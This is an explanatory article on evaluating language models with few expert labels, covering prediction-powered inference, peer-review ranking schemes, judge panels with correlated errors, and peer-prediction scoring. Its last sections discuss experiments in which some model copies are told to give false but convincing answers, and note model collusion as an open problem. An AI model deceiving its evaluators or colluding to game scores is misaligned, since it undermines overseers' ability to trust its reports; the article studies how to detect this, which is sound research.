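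In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen, but by about 14 points instead of 5. Doubling the labels from roughly 120 to 240 per model hardly changed this. The method is guaranteed to be right on average over random samples, but Fiedler used only one division of the questions into labelled and unlabelled parts, so an unlucky division may explain the overshoot. On the other three subjects, the estimates were much closer to the true differences, and their uncertainty ranges included them.

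A designer can make each comparison more precise by choosing $\lambda$ separately for each pair of models. But a model's estimated score may then differ from one comparison to the next, and Dorner and colleagues note that the comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking.

### At best, twice the labels

It would be convenient if millions of cheap verdicts could replace most of the labels, but Dorner and colleagues show that there is a limit. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct labels for one candidate. However many verdicts the designer collects, the labels can become more valuable only by a factor of

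$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

For the stronger candidate in the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.09. A hundred labels plus any number of verdicts therefore give an estimate at most as precise as 110 labels alone would, even though the agreement rate is 80%. For the weaker candidate, $\rho^2$ is 0.25 and the limit is 133 labels. More verdicts remove the random error in the judge's score, but the designer still needs labels to measure its bias.

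This limit applies to any correction that is unbiased, treats the judge as a black box and uses randomly chosen labels. The judges in AICET's study reject less than a quarter of the wrong answers, and for judges like these, related results by Dorner and colleagues imply a gain of at most a third.

Their main theorem concerns candidates at least as good as the judge. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the candidate's true score, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half and the verdicts can at most double the value of the labels.

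Suppose a candidate gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 100 mistakes in grading them. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of right ones. It then rejects 200 answers, of which only half are wrong. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so each label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. The factor approaches 2 only as the candidate and the judge both approach perfect accuracy. In the yes-or-no test where the judge's key reversed the ranking, it is at most 1.125.

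The theorem applies to right-or-wrong verdicts. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead, using an adapted measure of agreement. The condition on the agreement rate makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. On a yes-or-no test, for example, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy, so the condition means the judge is no better than the candidate.

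This leaves two main ways to save more labels. One is to choose tasks where checking is much easier than answering, so that even a weaker model can judge well. The other is to evaluate candidates that are weaker than the judge, which is useful for companies choosing a cheap model. If the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises to $2/\epsilon$. A judge that is wrong about 5% of the answers of a candidate with a 20% error rate could therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to eight.

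In practice, the savings were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations on three benchmarks and calculated the largest possible gain:

- On MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below 2.
- On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some candidates but never passed it.
- On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

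Using probabilities helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B assigned a probability to each MMLU answer, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5 points less accurate than the judge. It stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also looked at MMLU's 57 subjects separately, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, no subject had a factor above 2. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the candidate, so it applies equally to a new judge and a newer candidate.

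Doubling the value of expert labels can still save a lot of money. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that without such a method, a designer must choose between an imprecise score from a few labels and a biased score from many verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) considers platforms that rank models by users' votes. These platforms would prefer not to show users weak models too often, and the judge's verdicts let them show them less often without making the ranking less precise. But the paper also proves that unless the judge is perfect, a reliable ranking requires the platform to keep collecting human votes.

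### Setting bounds on the judge's mistakes

Dorner and colleagues' limit applies to unbiased estimates. A designer with very few labels may do better by accepting a small bias in exchange for less random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by setting a limit on how bad the judge can be.

Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates $b$, $p$ and $q$ together. Each labelled answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is right and whether the judge accepts it. For example, the chance that an answer is right and accepted is $bp$. For an unlabelled answer, the designer knows only the verdict, and the chance of acceptance is $a = pb+(1-q)(1-b)$. The method finds the values of $b$, $p$ and $q$ that make all the observed counts most likely, keeping $p$ and $q$ within set ranges.

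The ranges come from the labelled answers. If the judge accepted 75 of 91 right answers and rejected 5 of 9 wrong ones, $p$ would have to lie between about 0.77 and 0.86, and $q$ between about 0.38 and 0.71. These are 75% credible intervals, so each has a 75% chance of containing the true value if all values were equally likely beforehand. They narrow as more answers are labelled. Without them, a small sample can produce implausible estimates of the judge's error rates, which distort the estimate of $b$.

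Shen and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B judging how often a very small Qwen model misclassified toxic comments, and with Llama 3.3 70B judging how often Alpaca 7B gave unsafe answers. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best competing methods, including prediction-powered inference. A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates its error rates separately in each group. This reduced the error by up to 23% on toxic comments and just over 30% on unsafe answers. Because squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the basic method reduces error at best as much as adding about 10% more labels would, and the grouped version as much as adding about 40% more. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

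Bounds that exclude the judge's true error rates introduce a bias. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the designer fixes $p$ and $q$ at exact values. If those values are wrong, the bias remains however much data the designer collects, so an unconstrained method eventually does better. When failures are rare, a mistake about how often the judge rejects good answers matters more than an equally large mistake about how often it catches bad ones. With a 5% failure rate, it matters 19 times as much. This analysis doesn't cover the ranges the method uses, which come from the same labels as the final estimate.

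Both tests also paired a weak candidate with a stronger judge, which is the easier case. They measured how accurately the method estimated one model's failure rate, so it is unclear how much the method would help rank several closely matched candidates that are better than the judge.

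## Models grading one another, and the mistakes they share

When labels are scarce, a designer can also use a pool of models that answer the same questions and grade one another's answers. The grades give some information about which models to trust. For example, a model that grades at random will often disagree with the others. Several algorithms use patterns like this to rank the models without labels. These algorithms work best when the models make different mistakes, but current models often make the same ones.

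### PiCO

In *PiCO*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume that models that give better answers are also better at grading. They borrow this idea, which they call the consistency assumption, from academic peer review.

Their method has two stages. First, every model answers every question. A program pairs up the answers, hides the models' names, and sends each pair to five randomly chosen models from the pool. Each reviewer picks a winner or declares a tie.

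In the second stage, each model $s$ has a weight $w_s$, which starts at a random value. The score of model $j$ is the total weight of the votes for its answers:

$$G_j = \sum_{\text{reviews}} w_s \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{reviewer } s \text{ prefers } j\text{'s answer}].$$

Suppose two reviewers with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 prefer one answer, and three reviewers with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 prefer the other. The first answer adds 1.7 to its model's score. The second adds only 0.6, although it got more votes.

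The algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise the correlation between $w$ and $G$. Changing the weights also changes the scores, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until both settle. It then removes the lowest-scoring model from the reviewers, though not from the ranking, and optimises again. It stops once it has removed about 60% of the reviewers.

Ning and colleagues tested PiCO on 15 models from around 2023. Most were small open models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, and the strongest was GPT-3.5. The questions came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 instructions. The table shows the number of inversions, which are pairs of models that a method ranked in the opposite order from people. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so a random ranking would have about 52 inversions.

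| Reviewers | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single model (average of all 15) | 38.8 | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| Majority vote | 22.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| PiCO | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 11.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 |

PiCO did much better than an ordinary vote, but GPT-3.5 alone did slightly better than PiCO on all three datasets. Ning and colleagues see this as a success, because PiCO nearly matched the best judge without being given its identity. That's fair, although most people in 2023 would have picked GPT-3.5 from this list anyway. In the paper's rankings, PiCO also puts GPT-3.5 first only on Chatbot Arena, and fifth on the other two datasets.

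Much of the gain seems to come from ignoring weak reviewers. With equal weights, there were 24 inversions on Chatbot Arena. When Ning and colleagues set the weights by hand, from 1 for the best model in the human ranking to 0 for the worst, the inversions fell only to 23. Optimised weights reduced them to 18, and the full method, which also removes reviewers, to 12.

### Peer Rank, PRE and UPME

Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, had already used the consistency assumption in a simpler algorithm, Peer Rank. Let $W_r^c$ be the share of contests that model $c$ wins according to reviewer $r$, with a tie counting as half a win. The score of $c$ is the weighted average

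$$\text{score}_c = \sum_r \alpha_r W_r^c.$$

All reviewers start with the same weight $\alpha_r$. After each round, the algorithm rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, divides them by their total, and uses the results as the next round's weights. It repeats this until the weights stop changing. Li and colleagues compare the process to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more.

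The test of Peer Rank used five models and 80 questions. GPT-4 received 48.8% of the voting weight, Claude 37.7%, and Google's Bard almost none. The weighted vote matched people's preferences in 67.3% of comparisons, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 had ranked GPT-3.5 above Vicuna, while people ranked Vicuna higher. Giving every model equal weight corrected that order but understated GPT-4's win rate, putting it at 74.9% when people's judgments put it at 82.2%. Peer Rank put it at 80.2%.

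A group of models that favour one another can end up controlling the scores in this kind of algorithm. Suppose three of five models are close relatives. When the relatives judge, each relative wins 70% of its contests and each of the other two models wins 20%. When the other two judge, each relative wins 30% and each of the other two wins 80%. With equal weights, each relative scores 0.54 and each of the others 0.44. Rescaling turns these scores into 1 and 0, so the relatives have all the weight from the second round on. The final scores are 0.70 for each relative and 0.20 for each of the others, even if the others are better models.

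The favouritism in this example is much stronger than in real models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, using four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, which is enough to matter in close contests. Changing the make-up of a panel balanced across the families changed 18.5% of the pairwise results.

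Some labels can prevent a takeover. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *PRE*, gave eleven models a qualification exam, in which they graded answers that people had already compared. A model had to agree with people more than 60% of the time to become a reviewer. Its vote then had a weight of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is its agreement rate in the exam. A reviewer with a rate of 74% therefore counts about 2.6 times as much as one with a rate of 60%. On pairs of news summaries, the panel agreed with people 74.4% of the time and GPT-4 alone 73.7%. The panel's advantage was larger when the models scored each summary separately on a five-point scale (73.3% against 69.6%).

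Chu and colleagues also tried an exam without labels. A model passed if at least 55% of its preferences stayed the same when the order of the text in the prompt changed. This worked better than having no exam, but not as well as the exam with labels. In Ning and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, PiCO did best with 12 inversions, compared with 15 for PRE and 17 for Peer Rank, even though PRE used labels.

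UPME, in which models write questions about images, chooses its weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(G_j - w_j)^2,$$

so that each of the $m$ models has a weight as a reviewer close to its own score as a candidate. Zhang and colleagues report that the scores had a correlation of 0.944 with the true scores on MMStar and 0.814 on ScienceQA. GPT-4o, the best single judge, reached 0.878 and 0.617, and Peer Rank reached 0.838 and 0.636. The weights explain only part of UPME's advantage. Its reviewers also graded visual reasoning, and a separate model measured how well each answer matched the image. Without these two additions, the correlation on MMStar was 0.854.

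### Estimating accuracy without labels

Another approach does not need the consistency assumption. It estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree, without using any correct answers. Three judges are enough if they make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three judges decide whether each answer is right or wrong. Assume that judge $i$ is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, with accuracy $p_i$, and that a mistake by one judge doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Two judges agree when both are correct or both are mistaken, so their agreement rate is

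$$A_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Let $c_{ij}$ be twice this rate minus 1. Multiplying out gives

$$c_{ij} = 2A_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

The designer can observe all three values of $c$. Combining them cancels out judges 2 and 3:

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = (2p_1-1)^2.$$

For example, if the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of $c$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula gives $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. The square root is 0.8, so $p_1$ is 0.9. Relabeling the judges and repeating the calculation gives the other two accuracies.

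But the square root could also be −0.8. Judges with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often, so the data fit equally well if all three are mostly wrong. The designer has to assume that they are mostly right. That assumption is usually reasonable for a whole benchmark, but less so for a set of questions about common misconceptions.

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general model in 1979. It allows any number of judges, more than two possible verdicts, and judges that make one kind of mistake more often than another. Each judge $j$ has a confusion matrix, in which $\pi^{(j)}_{mn}$ is the probability that the judge gives verdict $n$ when the correct verdict is $m$. The algorithm knows neither the matrices nor the correct verdicts, so it estimates them in turn:

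- It uses the current matrices to calculate how likely each possible verdict is to be the correct one for each answer.
- It treats these probabilities as if they were labels and uses them to recalculate the matrices.

In the first step, the probability that $k$ is the correct verdict is proportional to

$$\alpha_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,y_j},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is how common verdict $k$ is overall and $y_j$ is judge $j$'s verdict. Suppose judge 1 in the example accepts an answer and judges 2 and 3 reject it. If half of all answers are right, the odds that this one is right are $9 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.96$, or a chance of 49%. The two weaker judges together just outweigh the strongest.

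In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this model to four small language models that graded one another's answers. For each question, they kept the answer with the highest estimated grade. Across four datasets, the chosen answers scored 67.8 on average, compared with 67.4 when the grades were simply averaged and 62.7 for the best single model. Most of the gain came from having the models grade one another, since estimating their reliability added only 0.4 points.

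### When two judges share errors

Now suppose judges 1 and 2 learnt some of the same misconceptions. Their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but they are both wrong on 5% of the answers, instead of the 2% expected if their mistakes were independent. They therefore agree on 80% of the answers, and $c_{12}$ rises from 0.48 to 0.60. Judge 3 still makes its mistakes independently.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 1 and 2 share errors |
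|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The formula treats the extra agreement between judges that share errors as evidence of accuracy, so it raises their estimated accuracy and lowers that of the independent judge. A method that uses these estimates as weights will give less influence to judge 3, the only judge that might correct the shared mistakes. This happens even though the correlation between the errors of judges 1 and 2 is only 0.25.

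With three judges, the designer would see no sign of the problem, because three agreement rates are just enough to calculate three accuracies and the estimates fit the data perfectly. With four or more judges, there are more agreement rates than accuracies, so a closely related pair may show up as a poor fit.

Adding judges doesn't help if they share the same mistakes. Suppose all the judges have learnt a common set of beliefs that is wrong on 15% of yes-or-no questions, and each judge independently departs from those beliefs on 10% of the questions. The judges agree with one another exactly as often as they would if the common beliefs were true, so the accuracy estimated from their agreement is 90% for every judge. The real accuracy is $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 78\%$. If a developer trained a model on the panel's verdicts, the same mistakes would enter the reward.

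Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, try to model the dependence between judges directly. They borrow the Ising model from physics and give each pair of judges a coupling, which describes how strongly the two tend to vote together when the correct label is held fixed. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. The log-odds that the answer is right are then

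$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k.$$

Methods that assume independence leave out the last sum, which matters only when the couplings differ between right and wrong answers. Otherwise the sum disappears and the best rule is a weighted vote.

Ignoring the dependence between judges can, in theory, cause large errors. In one example, judges split roughly evenly on wrong answers but nearly all vote the same way on right ones, sometimes all accepting and sometimes all rejecting. Each judge alone is no better than chance, and a method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes, however many there are. Yet a rule based only on how one-sided the vote is becomes almost perfect as the number of judges grows. In another example, every judge is better than chance, but assuming independence still leads to errors that adding more judges doesn't eliminate.

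These examples are artificial, and their optimal rules rely on knowing how the judges depend on one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested their method with six judges on three real tasks (relevance, toxicity and summaries), where it did better than the classical methods.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly using results from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and on HELM, 71 models had answered 14,042. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway.

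When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people choose them too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both gave the right answer will look as if they made the same mistake. These figures therefore probably overstate how many errors come from something the models have in common.

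Differences between pairs of models are harder to explain in this way. After controlling for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

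More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be because the questions strong models still get wrong are more likely to have a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Whatever the reason, a designer can't count on panels becoming more independent as models improve.

Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge, and marked the other models' answers as correct when they matched the judge's. Each judge tended to score models less accurate than itself too high, especially those from its own company, and more accurate models too low. Dorner and colleagues use the same two effects to prove that an answer key written by a weaker model can reverse a ranking.

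Judges that score longer answers also seem to share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges on seven datasets with graded scores and found that the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels on all seven.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

The usual argument for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real panels fall short of this.

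The panel's nine judges came from seven model families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main task, they decided for each of 1,000 MNLI items whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority's choice as correct.

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. If the average over all pairs is $\bar{\phi}$, the effective number of votes from $k$ judges is

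$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if they are uncorrelated, but as only one if they are perfectly correlated. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ votes. Five judges counted as 1.96 votes on average, and at this level of correlation even an unlimited number would count as only about 2.6.

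Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench. Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating judges that had the same error rates but voted separately.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
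| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Some of the 22-point gap on MNLI may have other causes. The simulation accounted for difficulty by using separate error rates for three groups of items, sorted by how much people disagreed about them. But items that people disagree about aren't necessarily hard for models. The labels are also debatable. For 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no answer had the support of half the people. On RewardBench, which has clearer labels, the gap was about 7 points, although the judges' errors were slightly more correlated than on MNLI.

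More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. The Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7% on MNLI, which was worse than a simple majority, perhaps because it gave more weight to judges that shared errors, as in the three-judge example. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Across the four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

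Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. Removing any one of six judges made the panel slightly more accurate.

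### The case for panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the original case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, they found that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias towards its own members' families.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kohli's results. Kohli compared the panel with the best of its nine members, and a designer needs labels to know which member that is. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the panel scored 72.0%, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. I think the best argument for a panel is that it protects a designer without labels from picking a bad judge, even if it improves little on a good one.

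A panel with few effective votes can also beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that Amazon used to check product data. Seven models, each with three prompts, decided whether the text about a product supported a claim such as "colour: silver". The panel checked 12,726 products for $290.50. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority vote matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge did better. Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

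However, the final labels depended partly on the panel. The program that generated the product texts had given each claim a label, and when the panel's majority agreed with that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without a human check. Experts decided only the 1,416 disputed cases, and the panel was right in 786 of them, or 56%. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, but they are the only ones in which an expert set the final label.

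A separate check gives stronger evidence for the panel. An expert reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. The expert upheld all 100 unanimous verdicts in this sample, a better record than unanimous verdicts had in Kohli's test. The task may explain the difference, since people rarely disagree about whether a text says something is silver.

Weighting the judges may help more when they differ widely in quality. *AGORA* (2026) uses only the judges' scores to estimate how closely each judge's scores follow answer quality. In tests with 100 random pools of judges, its combined scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of other standard methods. Its advantage over simple averaging grew as the judges differed more in quality.

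This could explain why weighting helped PiCO a lot but Kohli's panel very little. PiCO's pool mixed GPT-3.5 with models whose reviews were close to noise, while the error rates of Kohli's judges on MNLI all lay between 28% and 36%. But *AGORA* points out that weights learnt only from the judges inherit any bias that all of them share. Peer prediction is another way to use a pool without labels. It scores an answer by how much it helps a third model predict other models' answers.

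*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when a designer has a few labels, it is usually better to use them to calibrate the whole panel of judges than to find the most accurate judges and drop the rest. Calibrating means adjusting the panel's stated probabilities to match how often it is right. If the panel gives a set of verdicts a 90% probability of being correct and the labels show that only 78% of them are, the designer can lower the probability to 78%, even when every judge made the same mistakes.

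## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction needs only a model that can guess what other models will write, so nobody has to know which answer is right. A panel of judges, by contrast, has to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Economists devised the method for people. A website that wants honest product reviews can't check them, but it could pay reviewers who agree with each other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses a small example to show why this fails. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one pleases 45%, so 65% of buyers are pleased overall. If one buyer is disappointed, the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being pleased. A disappointed buyer who is paid for agreement is therefore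 more likely to be paid for claiming to be pleased than for telling the truth.

Miller and colleagues instead pay for the prediction that a review implies. The site, which knows these probabilities, uses the buyer's review to work out the chance that another buyer will report being pleased. This is 71% after a good review and 54% after a bad one. The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the site gave to the other buyer's actual report. For the disappointed buyer, the expected scores are

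$$\text{honest: } 0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 = -0.69,$$
$$\text{lying: } 0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 = -0.75.$$

A buyer can now expect a higher score for being honest than for lying, provided that the other buyer is honest too. But if all buyers always say they are pleased, each of them scores $\ln 0.71 = -0.34$, which is more than honest buyers can expect. No buyer would then gain by leaving a bad review, which would score $\ln 0.54 = -0.62$. The site also has to know all the probabilities in advance.

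The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes that last requirement. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Answer $k$ then earns

$$\log\frac{x_k}{y_k},$$

where $x_k$ is the share of people who gave it and $y_k$ is the average share that people predicted (a geometric mean). The highest scores go to answers that are more common than people expected. Accurate predictions earn points as well.

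In a talk on their paper *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen explain the intuition with a question from the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many turns does it make before it is back where it started? The correct answer is 4, because going around the large circle adds one turn to the 3 given by the ratio of the radii. The obvious answer is 3, and the person who set the question got it wrong.

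Suppose 20% of a group answer 4 and 80% answer 3, but on average the group predicted 5% and 95%. The answer 4 scores $\ln(0.20/0.05) = +1.39$, and the answer 3 scores $\ln(0.80/0.95) = -0.17$, although it would win a majority vote. The group underestimates how many will answer 4 because people who miss the trick don't suspect there is one, and those who see it know that most others will miss it.

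This works reasonably well with people. Prelec and two colleagues later developed a method that picks the answer whose popularity most exceeds people's predictions. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions such as state capitals and skin diagnoses. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and the scores heavily penalised people who claimed to know them.

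### Source, target and predictor

The version for language models that Qiu and colleagues tested gives models three roles. The source is the model whose answer receives the score, and the target is another model that answered the same question. A third model tries to predict the target's answer. Qiu and colleagues call it the expert, but it can be very weak, so "predictor" is a clearer name. The source's score is

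$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer}).$$

Suppose the predictor initially gives the target's answer a probability of 0.25. If an informative answer from the source raises this to 0.60, the source scores $\ln(0.60/0.25) = +0.88$. If a misleading answer lowers it to 0.20, the source scores $\ln(0.20/0.25) = -0.22$. Every candidate serves as both source and target, and its final score is the average of its scores as a source.

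To get these probabilities, a program shows the predictor three earlier questions with both models' answers, so that it can learn how the answers relate. The program then shows it a new question with the source's answer and calculates, token by token, the probability that the predictor assigns to the target's exact answer. It repeats this without the source's answers. Most of the text in each answer is the candidate's reasoning, so the reasoning counts for more than the final answer.

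Subtracting the second term removes the reward for every model giving the same answer. If every answer always praised the product, the predictor would predict praise without seeing the source's answer, so that answer would score zero.

### When honesty pays

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if all the models, including the predictor, share the same beliefs about how likely different combinations of answers are. This means no model can expect a higher score by being the only one to change its strategy. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score.

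The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. With honest answers and an accurate predictor, the expected score of source $s$ with target $t$ is the mutual information between their answers:

$$I(A_s; A_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(A_t \mid A_s)}{P(A_t)}\right].$$

A lie is a rule $\sigma$ that turns the source's real answer into a different one. The result can't contain any information about the target's answer that the real answer lacked, so

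$$I(\sigma(A_s); A_t) \le I(A_s; A_t).$$

This is the data processing inequality, which allows ties. For example, if all the models swapped "yes" and "no" and the predictor knew it, their scores would not change. The theorem is also about honesty, not truth, so a model that believes the circle makes three turns should answer 3 even if that is wrong.

Real models don't all share the same beliefs. A second theorem therefore assumes only that the beliefs of candidates and predictors are random draws from the same population and don't differ without limit. Honest answering is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of both. With probability $1-\delta$, no model can expect to gain more than $\epsilon$ by lying if the numbers of candidates and of predictors are each at least

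$$\frac{16C}{\epsilon}\log\left(\frac{C}{\epsilon}+\frac{K}{\delta}\right).$$

$K$ is the number of possible answers, and $C$ is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly two models' answers can be associated and one on how far beliefs can differ. If $C$ is ten times $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ is 0.05, the formula gives about 720 candidates and 720 predictors for a question with four options, and nearly 800,000 of each for free text of up to 1,023 characters. Smaller pools may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The main experiments used about four candidates and often a single predictor.

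Both theorems cover the case where one model lies and the rest are honest. They don't rule out collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave as an open problem.

The theorems also compare a model's score with what it would get by answering differently, whereas a benchmark compares it with its rivals' scores. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)} = \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)},$$

so two answers help an accurate predictor equally in both directions. If there were only two candidates, each would earn the same from the other on every question, however much better one of them was. With more candidates, a well-informed model can pull ahead because it shares information with more of the others. Qiu and colleagues report that the method often works with two candidates as well, but this probably depends on the predictor being inaccurate.

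### Tests with honest and deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains from existing tests and rewrote them to take free-form answers. They used the answer keys only to check the results. With the small model Mistral 7B as the predictor, the larger of the three Llama 3.1 models tended to score higher than the smaller ones.

The scores, averaged by domain, had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method seems to work best where a correct answer comes with reasoning that other models are likely to share.

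In the main experiments, which tested deception, some copies of the same model answered honestly and others were told to give false but convincing answers. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores identified the honest copies. Ordinary judges, which rated each answer from 1 to 10, did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the candidates were more than 100 times larger than the predictor, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. The smallest predictor had 135 million parameters.

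Their explanation is that a strong predictor can work out the answer without the source. A weak predictor has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive source does it more damage.

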